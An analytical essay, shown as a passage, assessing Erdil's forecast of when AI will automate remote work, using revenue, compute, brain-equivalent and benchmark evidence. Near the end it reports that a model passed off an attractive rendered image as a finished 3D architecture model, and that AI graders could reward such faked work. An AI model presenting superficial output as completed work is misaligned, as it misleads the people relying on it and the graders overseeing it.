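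In 2026, Nvidia's annualized revenue is more than twice that of the entire generative AI market, which You and Bye put at almost $200 billion, citing the research firm Exponential View. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) attributes $60.1 billion of the quarter's sales to the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses. Many of these buyers rent the chips out and need future customers to recoup what they spent. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

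Nvidia's revenue also depends on how much it can charge. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, is about 75%. If competitors forced it to halve its prices, its revenue from the same chips would fall by half, even though AI would be no less capable. Customers might also switch to chips Google designs with Broadcom, which would slow Nvidia's revenue growth even if AI as a whole had not slowed.

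The threshold is also too high for Nvidia's revenue. If AI did all remote work and customers paid $20 trillion for it, some of that money would have to cover the sellers' electricity, buildings, staff and profit, so Nvidia couldn't receive all of it. Elsewhere in the essay, Erdil calls $10 trillion a year a "generous" budget for data-centre computing 20 years from now. Using that as Nvidia's threshold removes the last doubling, so the 30% curve reaches it in 17 or 18 years instead of 26.

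The forum commenter's deeper complaint was that one can't extrapolate a trend without knowing what drives it. Another participant attributed the trend to chip factories switching from other customers to AI companies, which allowed AI computing to grow much faster than the chip industry. This switch must eventually end, and the participant expected it to do so between 2027 and 2033. It is nearly complete at Nvidia, where data centres now bring in 93% of revenue. Further growth will have to come from new factories, higher prices or production capacity that other chip companies give up. This is a better reason to expect a slowdown than the internet precedent, because it identifies a limit that applies to AI.

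Switching to AI companies' revenue partly answers the objection, because their customers pay for work that AI does now. But customers may pay for tools that add little to what they produce. The commenter had looked for evidence that recent AI was automating labour or making workers more productive and found very little. Eighteen months later, Todd still saw no large effects on employment or GDP, although he had not expected any by then. Large effects would be surprising with AI revenue at about 1% of Erdil's threshold.

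### If AI costs less than a wage

Erdil's threshold assumes that AI earns as much as the people it replaces, but competition could push the price far lower. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of the wages, its revenue would be $2 trillion, and Nvidia would have needed fewer than four doublings from its level in late 2024. On the 30% curve, that would take seven years instead of 26. A tenfold cut in the price of AI labour shortens the timeline as much as removing the slowdown does. Erdil does not discuss price when he sets the threshold.

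AI prices are already falling. Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* cites an index in which the price of leading American models fell by almost a quarter within weeks of mid-July 2026, partly because of cheaper Chinese rivals. Anthropic said that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

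One reply is that people buy more of a service when it becomes cheaper. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026, and its revenue still grew by nearly half in a quarter. This supports the claim that revenue will keep growing better than it supports using $20 trillion as the threshold for automating remote work. Once AI has replaced today's remote workers, any further revenue must come from work that nobody pays for today, such as software too specialised to be worth a programmer's time. AI could earn $20 trillion partly from such work while people still did many of today's remote jobs, or it could do all of those jobs for much less.

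Slow adoption also makes revenue lag behind what AI can do. You and Bye expect that if AI stopped improving tomorrow, its revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more customers adopted it. Erdil's milestone concerns only AI's abilities, and revenue would reach the matching level only after companies were using AI nearly everywhere. Cheap AI and slow adoption therefore both make the revenue method's dates too late.

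Erdil addresses price elsewhere in the essay. He expects AI workers to be expensive when they first become able to do the hardest remote jobs, because running them will take a lot of computing power. If chips are scarce, customers will bid up the price of AI labour until it is close to a human wage, which would make $20 trillion a sensible threshold again.

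## How much computing power AI workers would need

Erdil's other estimate starts from hardware instead of revenue. He expects that when AI first becomes able to do a job, it will need at least as much computation as the brain of the person who does it now. If so, AI could take over human work only once the world's AI chips perform about as many operations as the brains they replace.

Erdil's first reason is that machines easily beat people at tasks for which brains are poorly suited, but their lead shrinks as they take on other tasks. By his estimates, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at the kind of work that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. His second reason is that AI models need more examples than people to learn the same thing. This reason is weak, because learning slowly increases the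 computing power needed to train a model, but not necessarily the computing power needed to run it.

### Matching the world's brains

Erdil estimates that the human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, the same figure Cotra used and about what one H100 performs. At that rate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP per second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, or one two-thousandth as much.

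Erdil then looks 20 years ahead. If chips keep improving at their past rate, a dollar will buy 3 × 10^20 operations. Spending $10 trillion a year would buy 3 × 10^33 operations a year, or 10^26 per second, about 12 times as many as all human brains perform. He doesn't know whether AI will use its operations more or less efficiently than brains do, so he treats this as a reasonable default estimate of when AI's work will become more economically important than people's.

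Based on his own figures, the date could be earlier. Going from 4 × 10^21 to 10^26 in 20 years means doubling every 16 months. At that pace, chips would match all human brains after 15 years, around 2040, which makes the last five of the 20 years a safety margin.

The price assumption also looks cautious. If a chip works for three years, a dollar spent on H100s buys about 3 × 10^18 operations, so Erdil's figure requires an improvement of about 26% a year over 20 years. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, $10 trillion a year would buy 10^26 FLOP per second after about 12 years. But performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the recent rate may not last.

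### How fast the stock of chips grows

An increase from 4 × 10^21 to 8 × 10^24 is a factor of 2,000, or 11 doublings. Epoch AI has estimated that computing capacity doubles every 7 months (90% confidence interval 6 to 8). The estimate is a trend line fitted to the chips sold each quarter since 2022, so it describes sales, not the chips in operation. It also includes 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy hardware. For the period since 2024, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

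The total stock has grown about as quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. About 16 million of them were running. Nvidia's share is a little over 60%, so its chips would have equalled about 4 million H100s at the end of 2024, which agrees with Erdil's figure. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. If that rate holds to the end of the year, the total will be about 52 million H100 equivalents, or 5 × 10^22 FLOP per second.

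The table shows when AI chips would match human brains for each of four doubling times. The remote work estimates use 900 million brains, a quarter of the 3.6 billion workers in GATE, based on Benzell's rough guess about how much work is remote.

| Doubling time | All brains, counting from the end of 2024 | All brains, counting from the end of 2026 | Remote workers' brains, counting from the end of 2026 | Effect of a tenfold error in the brain estimate |
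|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.4 years (2031) | 4.2 years (2031) | 2.4 years (2029) | 1.9 years |
| 9 months | 8.2 years (2033) | 5.4 years (2032) | 3.1 years (2030) | 2.5 years |
| 12 months | 11 years (2035) | 7.3 years (2034) | 4.1 years (2031) | 3.3 years |
| 20 months | 18 years (2043) | 12 years (2039) | 6.9 years (2033) | 5.5 years |

The growth rate matters more than the size of the brain estimate. If the brain performs 10^16 FLOP per second instead of 10^15, the date moves back by two to six years, while slowing the doubling time from 7 months to 20 moves it back by twelve when counting from 2024. Numerical precision matters even less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts H100 equivalents in 8-bit operations, while Erdil's projection uses 16-bit operations. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about twice its 16-bit rate. Nobody knows which precision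 suits a comparison with the brain, but choosing 8-bit would reduce the number of doublings needed by only one.

Present growth will be hard to sustain. If the stock of AI chips doubles every 9 months and reaches 8 billion H100 equivalents in 2032, manufacturers must sell nearly 5 billion of them in the final year. A Blackwell B200 cost about $37,000 in 2025 and equalled 2.5 H100s, which is roughly $15,000 per H100 equivalent. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the final year's chips would cost about $5 trillion. At 30% a year, which Epoch gives as the historical rate, they would cost about $13 trillion. Both totals exclude buildings, networks and power.

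Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and already takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI thinks once leading laboratories run out of other companies' chips to take over, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Erdil expects that acceleration to come after broad automation, so he has good reason to assume that the doubling time will lengthen. Even so, the stock of computing power grew about eightfold in the two years after 2024, whereas a doubling time of 16 months would have given less than threefold growth.

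### Whose brains count

Erdil says that AI will need at least as much computing power as the people who now do remote jobs, but he then compares AI chips with every brain in the world. That includes the brains of children, retired people, farmers and nurses, which are irrelevant to when AI could replace remote workers such as accountants. Counting only remote workers reduces the computing power needed by about three doublings.

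Chips can also run all the time, whereas a full-time employee works about 1,900 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Counting only the hours people work reduces the requirement to 2 × 10^23 FLOP per second, about four times the stock at the end of 2026. The world would have that much hardware in the middle of 2028 if the stock doubles every 9 months, or in early 2030 if it doubles every 20 months. Not all of it would be available to replace workers, because developers also use chips for research and training, and companies such as Meta use them to choose advertisements and posts.

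A common objection to the brain comparison is that developers can train a model once and run any number of copies, while every new accountant has to learn accounting separately. Copying greatly reduces the computation needed for learning, but Erdil's rule concerns the computation that AI needs while it works. At 10^15 FLOP per second, one person's brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in its first 20 years. The largest training run at the start of 2025 took 5 × 10^25, about as many as 80 people's brains perform in those years, and the resulting model could serve hundreds of millions of users. This is a strong reason to leave students and children out of the count, but it doesn't give us reason to expect each copy to work with less computation than a brain.

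Another limitation is that the brain comparison is more useful for estimating when AI could replace people in large numbers than when it could match them. Erdil is forecasting when AI will be able to do all remote work, and a system could have that ability years before there were enough chips to replace everyone. Conversely, there could be enough chips before anyone knew how to build such a system.

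### GATE's digital workers

*GATE* sets a different computing requirement for each task. Once trained, a digital worker doing the hardest tasks needs 10^24 eFLOP a year, or 3 × 10^16 per second, about 30 times Erdil's figure for a brain. A task halfway between the easiest and the hardest needs only about a thousandth of the brain figure. Averaged over all tasks, a digital worker needs 1.5 × 10^15 eFLOP per second. Replacing all 3.6 billion workers would initially take about 5.5 × 10^24 eFLOP per second, close to Erdil's 8 × 10^24 for all human brains.

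The two estimates agree partly by accident, because Erdil assigns the same amount of computing power to every person, while GATE counts only workers and assigns them very unequal amounts. In GATE, the hardest 10% of tasks account for almost 90% of the computation. Neither set of numbers is based on measurements of AI doing work.

The two calculations differ more in how they treat software. GATE counts effective compute, so better algorithms reduce the number of chips each digital worker needs, while Erdil's arithmetic leaves out algorithmic progress. At GATE's starting rate of 70% a year, software would become 100 times as efficient in just under nine years. With that software, the chips in existence at the end of 2026 could run enough digital workers to replace everyone.

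He leaves out software gains because they make familiar tasks cheaper, while he is concerned with tasks that AI has only just learned to do, which he expects to start out expensive. His argument is therefore consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

This defence works for the last tasks that AI masters but not for the total computing power needed. Suppose that AI learns bookkeeping in 2027 and the hardest kinds of management in 2037. By 2037, the computation needed for bookkeeping would have had ten years to fall, and only the newest tasks would need as much computation as a brain. Assuming a brain's worth of computation for every remote worker therefore overstates the hardware that full automation requires, unless most remote jobs contain some of the hardest tasks.

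### Revenue per chip

Erdil knew these objections and had made some himself in earlier writing. He replied that AI already has the advantages people cite, yet they had not made its hardware unusually productive. In early 2025 the world had a few million H100 equivalents in data centres, and the AI industry earned a few tens of billions of dollars a year. That is roughly $10,000 per H100 equivalent, about the same as world output per person. Although the models had improved dramatically since the release of ChatGPT, revenue per chip had stayed fairly constant; total revenue had grown because the industry added chips.

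World output per person understates what a worker produces, because it includes people who don't work. Output per worker is closer to $30,000. By Erdil's measure, a chip that performs as many operations as a brain, running day and night, earned about a third of what an average worker produced.

The next table shows the ratio recomputed from You and Bye's revenue figures and Epoch's estimates of installed compute. The 2026 rows for OpenAI and Anthropic assume that each company's computing power is growing fourfold this year, as Epoch expected in May. The row for the whole market assumes growth of 2.6 times a year.

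| | Annualized revenue | H100 equivalents in use | Yearly revenue per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | $5.5 billion | 0.4 million | $14,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $21 billion | 1.7 million | $12,000 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $40 billion | 4.3 million | $9,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1 million | $9,000 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | $65 billion | 2.2 million | $29,000 |
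| Whole generative AI market, June 2026 | $175 billion | 26 million | $7,000 |

OpenAI's results fit Erdil's claim that growth comes from adding chips. Its revenue rose about sevenfold in 20 months, while revenue per chip fell by about a third. Revenue per chip for the whole market is also near $10,000, but this figure is rough because many of the world's AI chips run advertising systems and other software whose revenue does not count as generative AI. The chip count is also uncertain. Epoch estimates that 16 million chips were in operation at the end of 2025, but the number could be as low as 12 million.

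Anthropic is the exception, as its revenue per chip roughly tripled in seven months. Some of that revenue comes through cloud platforms, whose chips the table leaves out. Including them would lower the July figure to about $23,000. Anthropic may also have had more than a million H100 equivalents to begin with. Revenue per chip still rises after either correction.

Erdil saw "no reason to expect a dramatic increase" in revenue per chip before AI had automated the economy, and thought it might even fall by 2030. Anthropic's growth came largely from coding agents, which help some of the world's best-paid workers. This supports another objection Erdil considered, that scarce chips will go to replacing the most productive people first, so AI will earn more per chip than an average worker would. Seven months of data from one company is too little evidence to overturn his claim about the industry,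 but it shows that a better product can earn much more from the same hardware. Fully automating remote work would still require enough chips to do everyone else's job, but higher revenue per chip would pay for those chips sooner.

A constant ratio is also poor evidence about productivity. Suppose AI earned $100,000 a year on hardware costing $15,000. Cloud companies would order more chips, sellers of AI would compete for customers, and prices would fall until revenue per chip was again close to the cost of owning one. An H100 that costs $30,000 and works for three years has to bring in $10,000 a year to pay for itself, before electricity. Erdil's number could therefore stay near $10,000 however capable the models became, with the benefits going to customers.

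This explanation has limits. Chip factories take time to build, so a large jump in what AI can do should raise revenue per chip for a while. In 2026 the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%, even though newer chips offered more performance per dollar. Demand was apparently growing faster than supply, as one would expect if AI were becoming more productive per chip.

### What agents cost and how long they take

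Erdil predicted that AI would become slower and more expensive as people gave it longer and more varied tasks. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations based on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and completed 72.6% of the tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes per task and completed 65.7%. Both were far slower than a chatbot answering a question, but the newer model was faster and completed more tasks. OpenAI gave no times for people, so these results don't show whether agents are still less than ten times as fast as people.

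Programmers' spending gives a better idea of the cost. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. Over 250 working days that comes to $75,000, about five times the average worker's yearly wage worldwide. This is on top of the engineer's salary, since the tool only assists the engineer. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. At the prices of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, Apple's daily limit would buy 25 million output tokens.

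Epoch also estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could together produce with Kimi K2.6, and checked its method against 111 real runs of Kimi K2.6's predecessor. The chips could produce 6 billion output tokens a second with 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, as in long agentic work.

Those figures provide a test of Erdil's rule of one brain per H100. An engineer who used 25 million output tokens a day would occupy about 0.4 H100 equivalents with the shorter inputs and about 5 with the longer ones. An employee with Meta's average use would occupy between 0.02 and 0.2. The heaviest users of AI therefore already need about as much hardware as Erdil assigns to a brain. This supports his estimate, which he derived from neuroscience rather than from data centres.

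But these agents don't replace the engineers, and agents that did might need much more computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. More computing power might close part of that gap. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month.

Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens companies process grows about tenfold. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI every day all used it as intensively as those at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With long inputs, the upper figure is eight times what the chips in Epoch's estimate could produce. Epoch expects a shortage of computing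 power to make the best models more expensive and push ordinary users towards smaller models, although these smaller models would soon match today's best.

Erdil's timeline depends on how long such a shortage could last. Giving 900 million remote workers as much AI as Apple's heaviest users would take between 0.4 and 4.5 billion H100 equivalents. If the stock keeps doubling every 9 months, it will reach the lower figure in early 2029 and the upper one in late 2031. Hardware would hold back automation into the 2040s only if replacing a worker took vastly more computation than this. Even if the stock doubled only every 20 months, there would be about 100 H100 equivalents for every remote worker by the end of 2044.

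## Whether broad, messy skills hold automation back

If there will be enough chips for AI workers well before the 2040s, Erdil's date depends on AI still lacking skills that remote jobs require. He expects a long delay because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills easy for people, such as perception and movement, are often hard for machines, and vice versa. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests fairly easily, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old".

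### Why ordinary skills might be hard

Machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at picking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, attributes the difference to evolution. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to record, while the genome holds about 400 megabytes. The genome therefore can't encode what the brain knows, only how it learns. By the age of 30 a brain has performed no more operations than a large AI training run and has taken in far less data. If people still do some tasks better than AI, their brains must have better methods for learning them. Evolution would have improved these methods most for skills that are old and strongly affected survival and reproduction, such as sight and movement, whereas mathematics is too recent for evolution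 to have had much effect.

Skills that evolution has refined for so long should vary little from person to person. Mathematicians can differ tenfold in productivity, while no one's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's. People judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers stand out, so they think chess is hard and picking up a fork is easy. Erdil and Barnett discussed how misleading this can be in an Epoch podcast. Machines needed about 100,000 times as much computation to go from club-level chess to world-champion level, although the brains of a club player and a champion hardly differ in size or energy use.

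In a 2024 essay, Erdil predicts that AI will automate mathematics, scientific reasoning, software engineering, some forms of art and parts of senior management early. He expects the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated late because it requires dexterity. The late jobs are nearly all physical, so the essay gives little reason to think that automating remote work will take 20 years.

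### From eyesight to office work

In 2025 Erdil extended the argument to remote jobs, saying that besides abstract reasoning they require long memory, several senses, and the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when circumstances change. He told Barnett that people overlook these abilities because almost everyone has them to some extent. AI systems had improved much less in these areas than in mathematics. For example, Claude had read many walkthroughs of Pokémon Red and could have told a stuck player what to do, but it took about 72 hours to get out of one of the game's early caves.

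He also described a puzzle that a critic of language models had given to the models. A folder holds numbered files, one of which contains a password. If a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. Opening a file costs a dollar. The password must therefore be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random. Erdil thought that most reasoning at work was closer to this puzzle than to competition mathematics.

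His April 2025 essay supports the extension by arguing that machines' speed advantage over people shrinks from vast at arithmetic to less than tenfold at online research. But engineers have had more than 70 years to speed up arithmetic, while OpenAI had released its Deep Research agent less than three months before he wrote the essay. Some of the agent's small advantage may reflect how new it was rather than the difficulty of online research.

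The extension also fits poorly with the evolutionary explanation, which implies that skills are easier to automate when people differ widely in them. People differ enormously in how well they run a long project, so planning should be one of the easier skills to automate. Erdil's 2024 essay makes the same point about senior managers, whose work he expects AI to transform early. Short-term common sense is more plausibly an old and universal skill, but the essay offers no evidence of how much office work depends on it.

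*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* rejects the paradox, arguing that nobody has tested it and that it reflects which tasks AI researchers choose to work on. Researchers have little reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both. Among the remaining tasks, human and machine difficulty will seem inversely related even if they are unrelated overall. This weakens the paradox as a general law, though Erdil treats the paradox as only one signal among several.

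Barnett, however, argued from the same history that AI might master all the remaining domains within 10 to 15 years, if only three or four were left. It had already mastered games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the mid-2020s. Erdil answered that computing power had grown by nine orders of magnitude while AI mastered those three, and that it couldn't grow as fast for much longer. He also expected new gaps in AI's abilities to appear, as they had before. Models had learned to answer questions about what happens when one object is put on another, which sceptics had once thought decisive, but the economy had barely changed.

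Erdil expected AI to master another domain before 2030, but guessed that it would be long memory or combining several senses rather than acting on plans. He gave AI about a 15% chance of matching the human brain in general by then. In November 2023 he had thought that AI able to do any remote job was 40 years away. He told Barnett it was 30 years away, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a drop-in remote worker might arrive around 2045, the date his essay implies.

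Erdil also said he would change his mind if he saw a fast, clear trend on a test of these practical abilities that he could trust, or sudden competence at Pokémon games, especially unfamiliar ones with no walkthrough to learn from. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5 model had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, without maps or other aids. FireRed is a remake of the game in which Claude had been stuck, so the model has passed the easier version of Erdil's test. The harder version requires an unfamiliar game, and FireRed is too well known to count.

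### Clean tests

The most widely cited trend in AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to a progress report from METR (2026), so newer models had to be measured on longer ones.

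These are largely software tasks with checkable answers, which Erdil expected AI to master first, so his argument predicts rapid progress on them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common practice of extending the trend to knowledge work in general.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered much more of the labour market. They took tasks from the US government's list of occupations and kept those where a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. They gave realistic examples of these tasks to 41 models and asked people with experience of the work to grade the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits. The current version of the study has more than 60,000 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

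Across all models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, and 27% were better than an average worker's. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the spring of 2024 to more than 70% in the summer of 2025. If that pace continues, their success rate on most tasks will reach 88 to 97% by 2030. The researchers consider this an unusually fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow.

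Longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. When a task was ten times as long, the success rate fell from 60% to about 53%, whereas the relationship METR's researchers found in 2025 would lower it to about 34%. Outside software, how long a task takes a person is apparently a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Forecasts that AI will take over remote work once its time horizon reaches some number of weeks therefore rely on a relationship that may hold mainly for programming.

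The study is weak evidence against Erdil, because its design removed most of what he thinks is hard. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, the models wrote at most 700 words, and they didn't have to open files or consult anyone. A high success rate on such tasks also doesn't mean AI can do a whole job. If a job requires ten of them and the failures are independent, AI that succeeds at each 90% of the time will complete all ten only about 35% of the time.

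Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three tests that try to come closer to paid work. The best scores in February 2026 were very different:

- On GDPval, OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's 74% of the time.
- On APEX-Agents, which consists of tasks for bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, the best score was 30%. Models had to find what they needed among many irrelevant files.
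- On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, mostly in design, video, audio and other media, the best score was 4%.

The scores aren't directly comparable, because the tests use different standards and the APEX-Agents tasks were chosen to be hard for models. But a model could match professionals on written assignments and still fail almost every multimedia project.

### Three tasks from one job

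In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho, who had helped choose GATE's settings, gave AI agents three tasks from his own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt. He then estimated when AI would do each task well enough for him to use the result.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds of success by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for GATE | A working site with wrong projections and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
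| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | A readable draft with so many flaws that Ho would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

In the AI-built copy of GATE, economic growth fell from 5 or 6% to 3% as AI took over more work, which is nothing like the original. Publishing an article takes Ho about two hours of tedious copying and formatting. One agent couldn't copy and paste the text, so it scrolled through the document and read it from screenshots. This fits Moravec's paradox well, since AI could build a working but flawed economic simulation yet struggled with a chore any office worker could do.

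Writing is a weaker fit for the idea that a skill's age predicts when AI will master it. Erdil's 2024 essay put writing novels among the skills that AI would master early. Ho finds writing an article easier than building a website but expects AI to take longer to learn it. Ho thinks this is because developers can't easily measure whether prose has improved, and because programming is worth more money. On this account, a skill's age matters less than how easily developers can check the answers.

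Ho expects AI to be able to do all three tasks within years, not decades, but he doesn't expect to lose his job when it can. He would move on to whatever AI still did badly. If AI wrote better podcast questions, for instance, he would focus on asking good follow-ups during the recording. He expects AI to do large parts of his current work by about 2029, and his job to last "a handful more years" after that.

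The publishing task shows why it's risky to infer a long delay from a large gap in ability. Ho cites METR's finding that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, so a five-hour horizon would shrink to between three and eight minutes. But both kinds of horizon were doubling roughly twice a year. The gap is five to seven doublings, so visual computer use was only about three years behind. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would be at most two years behind. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% in late 2026 on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use.

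### Paid remote projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing Erdil's forecast because it uses remote projects that people did for money. The researchers bought finished work from experienced freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and kept 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

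An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Three people compare it with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time. In October 2025, almost half of the AI work was poor, more than a third was incomplete, and nearly a fifth included corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house looked different from one view to the next.

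Scores have risen quickly since then:

| Date | Best AI agent | Share of projects done at least as well as by the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for July.

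Better working conditions explain part of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the time limit and software had improved considerably. In Anthropic's November comparison, three other recent models scored between 18 and 21%, about half Fable 5.2's score. Better models must therefore account for much of the increase.

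This is the strongest evidence against Erdil's argument. The projects require sight, sometimes hearing, and many steps with professional software, and in 13 months agents went from failing nearly all of them to completing two-fifths. Erdil had expected such abilities to improve much more slowly than mathematics. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham still thought the index would take the longest of the three tests to saturate. The odds of success rose 27-fold over those 13 months, and if they keep rising at that rate, the best score will pass 90% in the autumn of 2027. That date is probably too early, because the remaining projects may be harder, but progress would have to almost stop to delay it until the 2040s.

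The index supports the study by Mertens and colleagues on one point, which is that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a game in real time, which a skilled person does quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't report a time horizon for the index. The results also support Erdil's broader point that AI's abilities are uneven in ways that are hard to foresee.

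Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could do all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser, such as the back end of a web service. Every project came with a clear brief and all the necessary files.

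An employee who spends months with the same colleagues has to learn what they want, remember why they rejected an earlier plan, and notice when the goal has changed. The index doesn't measure these skills. Brand and Burnham concluded that high scores on such tests would change jobs without eliminating them, with workers spending less time doing tasks and more time delegating them and checking the results. That is a good reason to expect full automation some years after the index approaches 100%. But we can't infer from it whether the gap will be three years or fifteen, and no test yet measures performance over months in one job.

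The paradox holds up better for physical work, but even there progress has been uneven. On RoboDojo Sim, a test of robot control in simulation, Claude's score rose from 27.6% with Fable 5.1 to 64.9% with Fable 5.2, though simulated objects are much more predictable than real ones. Erdil's milestone doesn't include physical work, but GATE's does.

### Teaching the missing skills

Reinforcement learning might teach AI to work in a messy office, as it taught AI to program. Developers would build simulated workplaces with email, shared files and unreliable colleagues, let models attempt whole jobs, and reward good results. The disagreement is about how long this will take, since Erdil doesn't dispute that it could work. He told Barnett that scaling up a new training method would probably solve the problem of acting on plans, and he co-founded Mechanize to build simulated workplaces.

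Erdil expects a long wait because real-world data is expensive. Evolution had billions of years of it, while developers have limited time and money. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) lists the cost of reward signals among the things forecasters should consider alongside AI's past progress. A computer can check a proof or a program almost for free, but many jobs have no such check. GATE can't represent this problem because it has no input for data.

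The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of the cost. Its developers collected 550 projects and kept 240, and each judgement took a person 11.4 minutes on average. If a laboratory trained a model on 10,000 such projects, with 64 attempts at each and one grader per attempt, the grading would take about 122,000 hours, or 64 full-time workers for a year. At $50 an hour, it would cost about $6 million, which is little for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Building the projects and running the agents would cost more, but human grading alone is no reason to expect decades of delay.

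Automatic grading would be cheaper but is still unreliable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its grades for older models matched people's. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished. A grader has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI judges often fail to do so. If developers used such a judge for training, they would reward models for faking the work.

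Time is a more serious obstacle than cost for jobs that unfold slowly. It may take a year to learn whether a manager hired the right person or a researcher chose the right project, and a faster computer can't shorten that year. Cotra described the same difficulty in terms of the effective horizon, or the wait for feedback. Simulations can shorten the wait, but only if their designers already know how clients, colleagues and markets would respond. A model trained in a poor simulation might learn habits that fail in a real company.

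However, AI may not need to practice year-long jobs directly. People don't get much of that practice either, and a long project consists largely of shorter ones. The index's developers keep 230 of the 240 projects private, so Fable 5.2's score suggests that skills learned in training carry over to new work. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by about the same amount on long and short tasks, but that larger models gained less on the long ones. They suggested that models may need extra reinforcement learning to combine short tasks into long ones. If so, simulated workplaces could be most useful for teaching AI to coordinate work it can already do.

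## Whether AI research can accelerate before the economy is automated

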